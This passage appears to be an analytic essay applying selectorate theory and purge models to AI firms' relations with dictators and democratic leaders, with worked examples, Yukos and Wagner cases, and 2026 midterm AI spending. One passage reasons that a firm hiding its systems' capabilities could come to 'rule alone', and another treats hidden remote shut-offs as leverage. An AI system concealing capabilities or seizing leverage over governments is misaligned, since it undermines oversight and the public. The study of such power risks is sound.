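The ruler breaks even when the firm's price is 5.9, which requires about a one-in-five chance that a new ruler would drop the firm. On these assumptions, substitution benefits the ruler only if the firm stays replaceable or the risk of a coup falls enough to offset the extra cost.

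The risk of a coup might not have to fall by much. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of losing office to a coup in each round, and discounts the future at the same rate as her supporters. Spending 120.6 instead of 109.9 would be worth it if it reduced that chance to 4.8 percent. It would not be worth it if depending on one firm made a coup more likely.

All this assumes that the challenger divides his budget equally. If he offered most of it to the firm, the ruler would again have to spend her entire budget to match him, and no reduction in the risk of a coup would make that worthwhile.

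The savings from substitution also depend on the coalition's initial size and are greatest when it is large. Cutting a coalition from 500 to 300 lowers the bill from 181.8 to 137.0, and with equal offers a sole supplier would raise it only to 139.9. But coalitions of that size usually consist of voters, and the ruler would have to change the law to remove them.

These amounts don't include wages or the cost of running the AI. A ruler might save far more than any of them if she no longer had to pay, feed and house several regiments, but the firm might instead charge her as much as the regiments had cost.

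### Income that needs no workers

Even a ruler whose army and civil service were fully automated might need people to pay tax. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examine what happens when a ruler doesn't need their taxes. A free press and the right to assemble help people organise a revolution, but also help them do business. A leader who relies on taxes loses revenue if she suppresses these freedoms, while one who relies on oil or foreign aid loses very little. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call income of the second kind "free resources", because it hardly depends on how much the citizens work.

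A leader with free resources and a small coalition can respond to a threat of revolution by restricting these freedoms. She must compensate her supporters for the loss with private goods. Being outside the coalition then becomes worse, so members are more loyal, and those who expect to stay are more willing to accept a smaller coalition.

The data partly support this. Among leaders with the smallest coalitions, additional non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with about half the risk of losing office. Oil income of the same size was associated with a risk about a fifth lower. Neither had a detectable benefit for leaders with the largest coalitions. But when the analysis included both oil and foreign aid, neither oil nor aid had a significant effect. Non-tax revenue is only weakly correlated with oil income (0.12), so the halved risk is not mainly due to oil. All of these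 estimates are less certain because the study measures coalition size (W) with the old five-point scale.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that income from AI would act in the same way. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of badly governed, oil-rich countries. Carvalho (2025) argues similarly in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that workers and the owners of capital have needed each other throughout history, but that AI and humanoid robots could end this. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms like public education and no reason to pay everybody a basic income. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

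Taxes on AI companies are still a long way from playing this role in a large country. The US federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, about four fifths of it from taxes on individuals' incomes and wages. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, AI companies would need taxable profits of about $2.4 trillion a year to provide a tenth of the total, far more than any company has ever earned. A small state could reach that share much sooner. If its government collected $20 billion a year and taxed profits at 20 percent, $10 billion of AI profits would be enough. The share could also rise without growth in AI profits if automation reduced wages and therefore the taxes on them.

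AI income would differ from oil income in ways that matter to a ruler. If an oil company leaves, the oil stays in the ground and the government can hire another company to pump it. An AI firm can move its profits, and perhaps its computers, to another country. The AI firm also needs customers, so a ruler who impoverished her own population would reduce the firm's sales unless it sold mainly to foreigners or to other automated businesses.

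Oil companies can rarely shut down a government's other activities, but Carvalho imagines AI companies launching the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a country's access to critical systems. A company that also paid much of the country's tax could stop its payments on the same day. A ruler who got half her revenue from such a firm would have less reason to fear her citizens, but a dispute over the firm's tax bill could be very dangerous for her.

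## Why rulers and powerful firms distrust each other

A ruler might prefer to keep a dominant AI firm out of her coalition, or to expel it before it becomes too strong. The original selectorate model can't explain that choice, because it gives every member equal weight. Other models of dictatorship allow members to differ in weight, and in some of them a member can lose his place by being too strong.

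### Three weak members against a strong one

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of purges within ruling coalitions in 2008. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) explains it with small examples. Each member of a coalition has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more power than the remaining members can throw them out, and the purges continue until no group is both willing and able to carry out another. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop purging, because no court would enforce it.

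Two people can't share power on these terms, since the stronger one throws out the weaker and takes everything. Three people can, as long as none is stronger than the other two combined. If their powers are 3, 4 and 5, the members with 3 and 4 could get rid of the member with 5. But the member with 3 won't agree, because the member with 4 would then get rid of him.

If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the first three have 12 between them, so they can throw him out, and afterwards none of them can safely betray another. He can't save himself by allying with two of them, because they know he would outweigh them combined. The strongest member therefore ends up with nothing. If his power were 13, he would outweigh the other three combined and rule alone.

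Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin suggest that Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, was in this position when his colleagues removed him after Stalin's death in 1953. If a fifth member with a power of 20 is added to represent Stalin, all five keep their places. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could overthrow him, but the member with 10 won't help because the other three would remove him next. By the same reasoning, a powerful firm might be safe under a more powerful ruler but in danger as soon as that ruler died.

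The fourth member could also be an AI firm. When several groups could take power and hold it, the model selects the one with the least total power, because its members get the largest shares. Keeping the other three at 3, 4 and 5 and changing only the firm's power gives these results, which extend the published example:

| Firm's power | Who rules | Firm's share of the spoils |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The members with 3, 4 and 5 | None |
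| 2 | The firm and the members with 3 and 4 | 22% |
| 4.5 | The firm and the members with 3 and 4 | 39% |
| 6 | The members with 3, 4 and 5 | None |
| 10 | The members with 3, 4 and 5 | None |
| 13 | The firm alone | 100% |

When the firm's power is 2, it is a better partner than the member whose power is 5, because it takes a smaller share. Once the firm's power passes 5, the others do better without it, and it gets nothing until it can outweigh all three of them.

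Power is fixed in the model, so the table compares firms of different strengths, not one firm as it grows. A growing firm could do better than the table shows. Suppose it joins with a power of 2 and helps to throw out the member with 5. Its remaining partners have 3 and 4, so it can remove both once its own power passes 7. They can't safely remove it before then, because the member with 3 doesn't want to be left alone with the member with 4. If these two members saw this coming, they would keep the member with 5 and shut the firm out from the start, even though the member with 3 would then get a quarter of the spoils instead of a third.

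A firm whose growth everybody can predict should therefore meet opposition early. One that improves suddenly, or hides how good its systems are, has a better chance of ruling alone. A firm with a power of 10 might even gain by giving some of it up, but only in a way it couldn't reverse, such as handing over a working copy of its models. (Whoever received the copy would become stronger, which the example leaves out.)

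In the council of five, the firm took everything because nobody could govern without it. Here the other three can govern without it, so its strength only makes it a threat. The model also assumes that a purge does no harm to those who carry it out. But a ruler who threw out a firm might lose the use of its systems for months, which would be a reason to tolerate a firm that the model excludes.

### Helpers who are too able

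Rulers have a similar problem with individual helpers. In 2011 Egorov and Sonin published a model of dictators and their viziers, or chief ministers. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A competent vizier can tell when the ruler is in danger. The ruler needs that information, but it also helps the vizier judge when to betray her.

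In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model a ruler who chooses how competent an adviser to hire. The least competent can only guess whether she is vulnerable, while the most competent always knows. If the adviser warns her, she can pay for a safe policy and survive. If he says she is safe when she isn't, she falls, and he may do better under her successor. If she survives, she finds out that he lied, and he loses his wage.

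Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five. If an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time sees signs of danger, there is a 69 percent chance that the danger is real. If the adviser is right only 60 percent of the time, the chance is 27 percent. If a new ruler would pay either of them twice his present wage, betrayal is worth on average 1.38 wages to the more accurate adviser and 0.55 to the less accurate one. The less accurate adviser stays loyal at his present wage because he can't trust his own judgement, but the ruler would have to pay the more accurate one more to keep him loyal.

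A ruler who has used repression is more likely to die if she loses power, so she puts more weight on loyalty and hires worse advisers. Egorov and Sonin think this helps explain Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He had given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and he ignored experts who did not support the war. Egorov and Sonin call the evidence about how he reached the decision anecdotal.

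An AI system that read the army's messages could give a ruler very good advice, but the firm that ran it might learn that the regime was in trouble before she did. A frightened ruler might therefore choose a worse system that she controlled herself.

In Egorov and Sonin's models, the vizier helps someone else take power. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which he can take power himself. A ruler who would probably lose a contest with a vizier governs without one, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability, like Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very capable ruler can safely appoint a very capable vizier, as Kemal Atatürk could with İsmet İnönü. Rulers are also less willing to have a vizier when holding power is very profitable, because the vizier then has more to gain from a coup.

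In the newer model, an AI firm should be a safer vizier than a general because a company can't become president, but its head could still take office or install an ally. Medieval Egypt's sultans similarly relied on enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, who had no claim to the throne. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and one of them soon replaced him.

The vizier in Egorov and Sonin's models never wants the throne, so being ineligible for office doesn't make him any safer for the ruler. A firm that expected to keep its contracts under the next ruler could betray the present one by failing to warn her of a threat. It might therefore be a safer helper than a general if the ruler had no serious rival, but a more dangerous one if a rival needed its support.

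### Promises that nobody can enforce

A ruler and a firm could both gain by working together if each could trust the other. The ruler would have to promise not to seize the firm or copy its models once she had learned to run them. The firm would have to promise not to withdraw its systems in a crisis or use them against her. In a dictatorship, no independent court can enforce either promise. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Svolik's finding that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions.

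Paying a supporter may not solve this problem. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, explains why with a three-step game. A potential rival first decides whether to build his own power base, for example by secretly forming ties with army officers. The dictator then decides whether to pay him, and finally the rival decides whether to rebel.

If the rival has no power base, he can't hurt the dictator, so the dictator pays him nothing. If he has one, he can take the money and rebel anyway. Let O be the value of holding office, f the fraction of it that his power base already gives him, v his chance of winning and r the cost of rebelling. He rebels if

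vO − r > fO

The payment doesn't appear in this condition because he keeps it either way. If O is 1,000, f is 0.2 and r is 100, he rebels whenever his chance of winning is above 30 percent.

Magaloni uses the game to criticise selectorate theory for relying on payments. The criticism is strongest when a single confrontation will settle everything, and weaker when a rebel would lose later payments, as in the selectorate model.

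Continuing payments don't protect a supporter from the ruler. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish sharing spoils from sharing power, and put the selectorate model in the first category. A ruler can pay her supporters in one round and still replace them in the next. She shares power only if she gives them some way to harm her for replacing them. A ruler who gives an AI firm a ten-year contract is sharing spoils, but she shares power if she lets the firm keep the only means of running the police computers.

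The difficulty is that a supporter can often use the same means to overthrow her. According to Meng and colleagues, a ruler shares power only if three conditions hold:

- The supporter can hurt her if she refuses.
- He would rather not attack her if she agrees.
- She would rather accept the limits on her power than risk a fight.

The last condition can fail even if refusing to share will eventually bring the ruler down, because she may prefer keeping everything for several years to sharing over a longer reign.

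Svolik's account of power sharing also depends on a threat. In Boix and Svolik (2009), *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, a dictator needs allies who are too weak to matter individually but could overthrow him together. Each ally has only a rough idea of what a challenger offers, and doesn't know what the others have heard. Let p be the fraction of allies who must join for a rebellion to succeed, b what an ally gets from the dictator and x his punishment if the rebellion fails. An ally who can't decide which side to take thinks that any level of support is equally likely, so he puts the chance of failure at p. Loyalty is then worth pb to him, and rebelling is worth the challenger's offer minus px. He joins if

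offer > p(b + x)

Suppose a rebellion needs half the dictator's allies to join, an ally's place is worth 1, and the punishment is 3. The challenger must then offer more than 2. If the dictator cheats his allies by giving them nothing, an offer above 1.5 is enough, so cheating makes a rebellion more likely. A firm that could bring him down alone would need to be offered only a little more than 1, because it wouldn't have to guess what anyone else would do.

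The dictator can also cheat in secret, for example by claiming that the government has no money to share this year. Boix and Svolik argue that councils and legislatures let the allies check such claims, so mistaken suspicions cause fewer rebellions. These bodies work only while the threat of rebellion is credible. In Boix and Svolik's data, export concentration and the end of the Cold War, two rough measures of the balance of power, each correlated with the existence of legislatures in the direction they expected.

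A ruler and an AI firm could each keep secrets from the other. The ruler knows what she has spent and whom else she is talking to, while the firm knows what its systems can do. If the police computers stopped working for an hour, she might not be able to tell whether it was a fault or a warning from the firm. Regular inspections by engineers whom both sides trusted could reduce such suspicions, but they would not protect the firm from a ruler who could already manage without it.

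The balance of power can also change after the ruler and the firm make a deal. Svolik (2009), in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the ruler's allies can still threaten a coup, from established ones, where the ruler has taken so much power that they can't. A firm whose systems helped a ruler watch her generals could push a regime from the first type to the second. The firm would then have fewer potential partners if she turned on it.

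### The cost of protection

If promises aren't enough, each side can try to make betrayal less harmful to itself or more costly to the other.

| Protection | Whom it protects | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | The ruler | Lowers the first firm's price and provides a replacement | Paying for two systems, one of them perhaps worse, and giving two firms access to secrets |
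| A state share in the firm | The ruler | Gives the state information, votes and part of the profits | The purchase price, and perhaps the trust of foreign customers |
| A state-run model | The ruler | Lets the government work without the firm | A great deal of money, probably for a weaker model, and dependence on whoever runs it |
| Assets and staff abroad | The firm | Puts part of the firm out of the ruler's reach | Exposure to another government, and suspicion at home |
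| Remote shut-off | The firm | Makes the systems less useful to a ruler who seizes the firm | Lost sales to cautious rulers, and the risk that someone else takes control of the switch |

Assets that can leave the country sometimes make a ruler behave better. Meng and colleagues cite research on medieval Europe, where many monarchs taxed trade and in return granted representation to townspeople whose wealth was easy to hide. They also cite a finding that China enforces the rule of law better in regions where foreign investors dominate, because those investors can take their money elsewhere.

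A remote shut-off is more provocative than money abroad. It protects the firm from seizure only if the ruler knows about it, and knowing gives her a strong reason to build a replacement. If she discovered a hidden shut-off, she would probably take it as preparation for a coup. If she began building a state-run model, the firm might in turn expect to be dropped once the model was ready, and raise its price or leave while she still needed it.

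### Yukos and the oil that stayed behind

Yukos was one of Russia's largest oil companies, and its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in the country. He gave money to opposition parties and discussed selling a large stake in the company to an American oil firm. In October 2003 the police arrested him. The tax authorities then claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos, and in December 2004 the state auctioned off the subsidiary that produced most of its oil. An unknown company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought it within days. A court convicted Khodorkovsky of fraud and tax evasion, and he spent ten years in custody.

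Yukos had a lot of money but little means of hurting Putin. In Magaloni's game, a rival without a real power base gets nothing, and the money Khodorkovsky gave to politicians did not give him one. His foreign connections didn't save the company either, because shareholders could move their money abroad but not the oil in Siberia. Yukos filed for bankruptcy in Texas to stop the auction, and a judge there issued a temporary order against it, but the sale went ahead. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

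The case also fits the example of the three weaker members, since other wealthy businessmen did not defend Khodorkovsky and most of them kept their companies. But it would look the same if Putin had already been strong enough to act alone, and nobody can measure the members' power well enough to tell which explanation is right. Rosneft's chairman, Igor Sechin, had worked for Putin since the 1990s, so an important part of the oil industry passed from an independent owner to a trusted aide. Egorov and Sonin cite research showing that even a casual association with Putin decades earlier greatly improved a person's chances of becoming very rich.

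### Wagner's march on Moscow

Wagner was a private army run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had made money from state catering contracts. It fought for Russia in Syria, several African countries and Ukraine. According to Putin, the state paid Wagner's fighters about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023.

Unlike Yukos, Wagner was armed. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independent command. About a week before the deadline, his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. The column was about 200 kilometres from the city when he agreed to go to Belarus in return for the state dropping the charges against him. Two months later he died in a plane crash. American officials thought an explosion had brought down the plane,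 and the Kremlin denied responsibility.

Prigozhin mutinied despite the payments, and the deal that ended the mutiny did not keep him safe. Once his column had turned back, he had much less power to make Putin honour it. The timing of the mutiny also fits the theory, since a supporter who is about to lose his only means of punishing the ruler has reason to use it while he can. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the heads of the army, not Putin, so he may have been bargaining and misjudged how far he could go.

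Both cases come from one country under one ruler, and both are well known because the relationship broke down, so they can't show how often such arrangements last. China's leaders, by contrast, have disciplined large technology companies without taking them over.

### What a ruler could seize from an AI firm

An oil field produces about as much right after a ruler seizes it as before. An AI model also keeps working, if she has the computers to run it, but it may soon fall behind newer models. Suppose a firm's work is worth 100 a year to a ruler and she pays 60 for it, a gain of 40. At the usual δ of 0.9, the arrangement is worth 400 to her. If she could seize the firm and keep getting the full 100 a year, that would be worth 1,000. If the engineers left and the systems lost half their value each year, seizing it would be worth only 182, and she would do better to keep paying. On these figures,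 the firm is safe as long as its systems would lose more than a sixth of their value each year after a seizure.

Rapid progress in AI therefore protects the firm as long as it depends on people who can leave. If AI systems could do most of the engineers' work, a ruler who seized the firm might be able to keep improving its models without them. She might not even need to seize the firm, because a model, unlike an oil field, can be copied by a spy.

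An AI firm has no army, so it can't occupy a city as Wagner did. But Prigozhin had to persuade thousands of men to follow him for several hundred kilometres, while a firm with a remote shut-off might need only a few engineers, who could be in another country. The ruler would have less warning and fewer people to bribe or frighten. If the firm then turned the systems back on in return for a pardon, it could end up in much the same position as Prigozhin, because the ruler would have little reason to honour the pardon unless she still needed the firm's next model.

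## Democracies

An elected leader needs millions of supporters, and an AI firm has no vote. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that the firm will matter less to a president than to a general who depends on a dozen people. Suppose a president needs ten million voters and has $1 billion to spend on private rewards. Each voter would get only $100, and many would care more about the quality of the schools.

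A reward of $1 billion would be enormous for a single firm. But the president would have to take the money from something else, so the firm's help must bring her more votes than spending it on voters would. A favour that costs the treasury nothing and few people notice, such as a legal exemption, is much easier to justify. In return, the firm can offer her money, persuasion or the votes of people it influences. It might also help her stay in power with the support of fewer voters.

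### How electoral rules set W

The number of voters a leader needs depends on the electoral rules. In a country with 100,000 voters, the winner of a direct presidential election between two candidates needs 50,001 votes. The same voters could instead be divided into 100 districts of 1,000, each electing one member of a parliament that chooses the prime minister. With two parties, a prime minister needs 501 votes in each of 51 districts, or 25,551 in total, and none in the other 49. With three strong parties, 350 votes might win a district, so 17,850 could be enough.

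*The Logic of Political Survival* uses this reasoning to put W at a quarter of the selectorate or less in parliamentary systems with single-member districts. In Britain's 2024 election, for example, Labour won 63 percent of the seats with about 34 percent of the vote. The American electoral college can have a similar effect, because a candidate who carries the right states can win with fewer votes than the loser.

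The size of W is harder to determine under proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes. A government with a majority in parliament therefore usually has the support of about half the voters. The book's main text says W can be well below a quarter in many of these systems, but one of its notes says those with party lists should behave like direct presidential elections.

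The earlier example with square-root benefits shows roughly how much these differences matter. The budget and the selectorate both stay at 1,000, δ stays at 0.9, and only W changes.

| Share of voters the leader needs | Leader spends | Share of that on public goods | Benefit to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (direct election) | 504 | 91% | 3.03 |
| 25% (districts, two parties) | 221 | 83% | 1.92 |
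| 18% (districts, three parties) | 147 | 78% | 1.52 |

The outsiders have a vote in all three cases, but they get much less when the leader can win without them. Districts also make a small amount of help more valuable. If ten of the 100 districts are close and 20 votes would change the result in each, 200 people could decide who governs. A firm that could find and persuade those 200 people would help a party far more by doing so than through its own employees' votes.

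### A hospital for the most loyal village

A leader can also spend less on rewards by making groups of voters compete for them. *Prizes, Groups and Pivotal Voting in a Poisson Voting Game* (Smith, LaGatta and Bueno de Mesquita, 2012) describes three villages of equal size and a party that promises to build a hospital in whichever one gives it the most votes. Suppose everybody plans to vote for the party. No single voter can change who wins the election, but if one stays at home, her village falls a vote behind and loses its one-in-three chance of the hospital. She will therefore vote for the party as long as that chance is worth more to her than the trouble of voting, even if she would rather the other party won.

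In the full model, nobody knows exactly how many people will vote. A voter's chance of deciding which group gets the prize is then proportional to 1/√n, where n is the expected size of her group. Her chance of deciding the election is proportional to

(1/√N) × e^(−N(√p − √q)²)

where N is the expected number of voters in all the groups, and p and q are the probabilities that a voter supports each party. If there are three groups of 10,000, p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the first expression is one in a hundred. The second is a decimal with more than seventy zeros after the point. In a large electorate, then, the prize can matter much more to a voter's decision than the parties' policies do.

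The secret ballot does not prevent this, because the party only needs to see how each precinct voted. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2009), in *Pivotal Patronage*, conclude that parties which run such contests set higher taxes, offer larger prizes and provide fewer public goods than parties which reward precincts without a contest. Parties can also punish districts for weak support. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita cite Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, who took public housing benefits away from districts that did not support him overwhelmingly.

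Evidence for the theory comes from Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party was in power for most of the late twentieth century. *A Tournament Theory of Pork Barrel Politics* (Catalinac, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2020) studied more than 3,300 municipalities between 1980 and 2000 and ranked those in each electoral district by their support for the party's winning candidates. Higher-ranked municipalities got larger transfers for local projects, and the gaps in transfers between ranks grew towards the top.

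Across districts, however, the money tended to go where the party had less support. Catalinac and colleagues think this is because some districts contain municipalities of very different sizes. Voters there can't tell whether the party will reward the most votes or the highest vote share, so the contest motivates them less and the party has to offer bigger prizes.

An AI firm could help a party run these contests by estimating support in groups smaller than a precinct, such as the nurses in one town. The firm's industry could also compete for a prize. Smith and colleagues mention that a party can reward an occupational group with favourable regulation, and *Motivating political support with group-based rewards* (Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2019) extends the theory to groups that contribute resources. By that reasoning, the industry that gives a party the most money could win a favourable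 law, much as a village wins a hospital.

### Why small groups get large favours

Even without such contests, democracies regularly give large private rewards to organised interests. Farmers are a tiny fraction of voters in most rich countries but receive generous subsidies. This is a serious objection to the selectorate account, particularly since Clarke and Stone found no significant relationship between coalition size and the original book's indicators of private goods.

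The economist Mancur Olson offered a different explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a law protects an AI firm from certain lawsuits and costs each of 200 million adults $10 a year. The firm gains $2 billion a year, so it would be willing to spend $50 million on lobbying. An adult who fought the law could save at most $10 a year, and she would save the same amount if other people defeated it without her help. The firm therefore lobbies for the law while the public doesn't organise against it. This argument does not depend on how many supporters the leader needs.

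Selectorate theory can accommodate some of these favours. It predicts that leaders with large coalitions spend a larger share on public goods, not that they stop buying private ones. Olson's later work with Martin McGuire came closer to selectorate theory. As Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, it also predicts more public goods as a society becomes more inclusive. But McGuire and Olson's model has no challenger, so it can't be used to work out what a firm would gain by threatening to support one.

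If Olson's account is right, an AI firm should get similar favours whichever party is in power, as long as the public doesn't organise against those favours. According to selectorate theory, the favours should instead depend on whether the firm helped the leader win office, and should stop when she loses it. They should also be larger where she needs fewer voters to win.

Olson's argument and the selectorate model also suggest different kinds of favour. Olson argued that a large member of a group may provide something that benefits the whole group if its share of the benefit is large enough. A dominant AI firm might therefore lobby for laws that also help its competitors. A leader in the selectorate model would rather give the firm something she can take back, such as a contract, than a general exemption, which would also help firms that support her opponents.

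Publicity matters more in Olson's account than in the selectorate model, which assumes that everyone already knows what the leader is offering. In Olson's account, a favour survives partly because few people have a reason to find out about it. Data centre construction has made the AI industry much harder for voters to ignore, and people who live near a planned site have enough at stake to organise.

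### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

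The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave Public First's network $1 million.

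Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a candidate who shared its views.

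Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most the industry spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

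Spending on safe seats can make a super PAC look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, did this. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. By the earlier test, a donor to a candidate who would have won anyway is not a member of her coalition, though the money may still make her grateful and can frighten other politicians. White thinks much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the losses have weakened it.

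Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, and that Democrats won control of Congress. The money may still have had an effect, since it was a bad election for Republicans generally and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without that support. But the donors to the pro-AI groups were clearly not indispensable, because Democrats won even though those groups put more money behind Republicans. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $18.5 million from the groups for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats.

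Both networks have one arm for each party, which is a sensible precaution when either party might win. In selectorate terms, though, this weakens their position, because a donor who already funds a leader's challenger has less left to threaten the leader with.

### What the companies asked for

The pro-industry super PACs mainly wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

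Replacing state laws with lighter national ones would help many AI developers, including ones that had opposed the politicians who voted for the change. The request for lighter national laws therefore fits Olson's account better than the selectorate account. Public First is harder to explain with Olson's account, because Anthropic backs it and the stronger safeguards it wants would presumably bind Anthropic too. Strict rules might still benefit Anthropic if its competitors found them harder to meet.

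Governments can also reward individual firms. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists subsidies, protection from antitrust cases, and priority access to chips and energy. If a firm received one of these soon after helping a president win, and the next president took it away, that would be better evidence for selectorate theory than any law that applies to all firms.

Some firms may not need to take part in elections. Technology companies produced 17.7 percent of Singapore's GDP in 2024, and Singh and Reuel argue that such dependence could let AI firms deter strict regulation by threatening to leave. A firm could make this threat to any government, however many supporters its leader needs to stay in power.

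### If persuasion becomes cheaper

Campaign money pays for attempts to persuade people, and AI might make those attempts much cheaper. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for whatever policy it wants and can pay to shift public opinion. Each extra percentage point of support costs more than the last, and the elite doesn't know which of two policies it will want in the future.

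Suppose that getting its way once is worth 100 to the elite, and that shifting opinion by x percentage points costs x². Moving opinion by 10 points costs 100, so the elite can afford to overturn a majority of up to 60 percent. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, it can afford to move opinion by 20 points and overturn a majority of 70 percent. (Kunievsky does not use these numbers, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.)

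A single elite in this model either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, because it can cheaply swing a divided public either way when its plans change. If two opposed elites alternate in power, each also has a reason to build a majority so large that the other can't afford to overturn it. Cheaper persuasion could therefore increase or reduce division among the public.

The model assumes that persuasion works and describes how elites would use it. It does not include the firm that sells them the technology. In selectorate theory, persuasion would not change W, the size of the winning coalition, but it could increase voters' affinity for a leader, who could then keep their support while giving them less.

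A firm that could produce this kind of affinity and refused to do so for her opponents might become very hard to replace. If both parties could buy equally good systems, much of the advantage would cancel out, although both would still pay the firms.

The AI industry has failed to persuade the public to like AI. Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll from September 2026 in which more than 75 percent of people had fears or concerns about AI's growth. This is only weak evidence about AI's ability to persuade, because the industry's campaigns may have relied mostly on ordinary advertising.

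### How W could shrink while elections continue

AI could help a leader more by reducing the number of votes she needs. In the country with 100 districts, a prime minister needs 25,551 votes if everybody turns out. If she can stop 40 percent of the people in her 51 districts from voting, 301 votes will win each district and 15,351 will keep her in office. AI could help her work out which voters to discourage, or how to redraw the boundaries so that her opponents waste their votes.

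W could fall much further after the votes are in. Suppose a board of five people certifies the results and no court will overrule it. Any three members could then keep her in power whatever the voters want, as long as somebody enforces their decision. If AI systems enforced it, she would need only those three members and whoever could shut the systems down. S would still be 100,000, because everybody would still have a vote. She would then have universal suffrage and rigged elections, the combination leaders like best, without the sudden seizure of power that Forethought describes.

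Members of a large coalition have reason to resist attempts to shrink it. In selectorate theory, they do better if the coalition grows than if it shrinks a little, and most of them would lose their places if it shrank a lot. But they can resist only if they notice the shrinking in time. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's index of coalition size would probably reflect the loss of an independent election board, but it might not reflect the redrawn boundaries and lower turnout that came before.

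Courts can stop the process early by rejecting unfair electoral boundaries or ordering a recount, and voters can remove the leader while they still have enough votes. A second AI firm could give the opposition similar tools, leaving neither side with much of an advantage. These protections depend on one another. A court order has little effect if officials ignore it, and a rival firm may stop helping the opposition if the government can punish it without going to court.

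The same institutions limit the firm's power. A new government can investigate the firm's contracts, and Singh and Reuel note that states can also bring antitrust cases, impose fines or restrict access to the electricity grid. A firm that wanted to escape these limits might help a leader weaken the courts and the opposition. As W shrank, the leader would have fewer other supporters to satisfy and could give the firm more.

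But the firm would also give up its own protection. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's blacklist in court, and SpaceX kept its contracts after its owner quarrelled with the president. If a firm helped a leader escape the courts, it could not turn to them if she later wanted its models for herself. It might still help her if it expected a competitor to do so otherwise, because being the only firm outside her coalition would be worse.

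## Juntas and monarchies

In a junta or a monarchy, the ruler depends on a few people from a small eligible group, such as officers who command troops or members of a royal family. As in the earlier example with ten supporters and twenty eligible people, the ruler must reward each supporter well to keep their loyalty, because a defector has a fair chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition.

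A place in such a coalition is therefore valuable. An AI firm that won one could expect to be well paid even if it had rivals, and existing members have good reason to keep it out.

### What the officers stand to lose

Suppose ten of a country's twenty senior officers keep its ruler in power, and an AI system could do the work of five of them. The budget is 1,000, δ is 0.9, all twenty officers remain eligible, and a challenger divides his budget equally. Applying the simplified formula to this new case gives the results below.

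| Who keeps the ruler in power | Each officer gets | Firm gets | Ruler's total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten officers | 18.2 | None | 182 |
| Five officers and a sole supplier | 21.5 | 167 | 274 |
| Five officers and one of two equal suppliers | 21.5 | 30 | 138 |
| Five officers, with a system the army owns | 25.8 | None | 129 |

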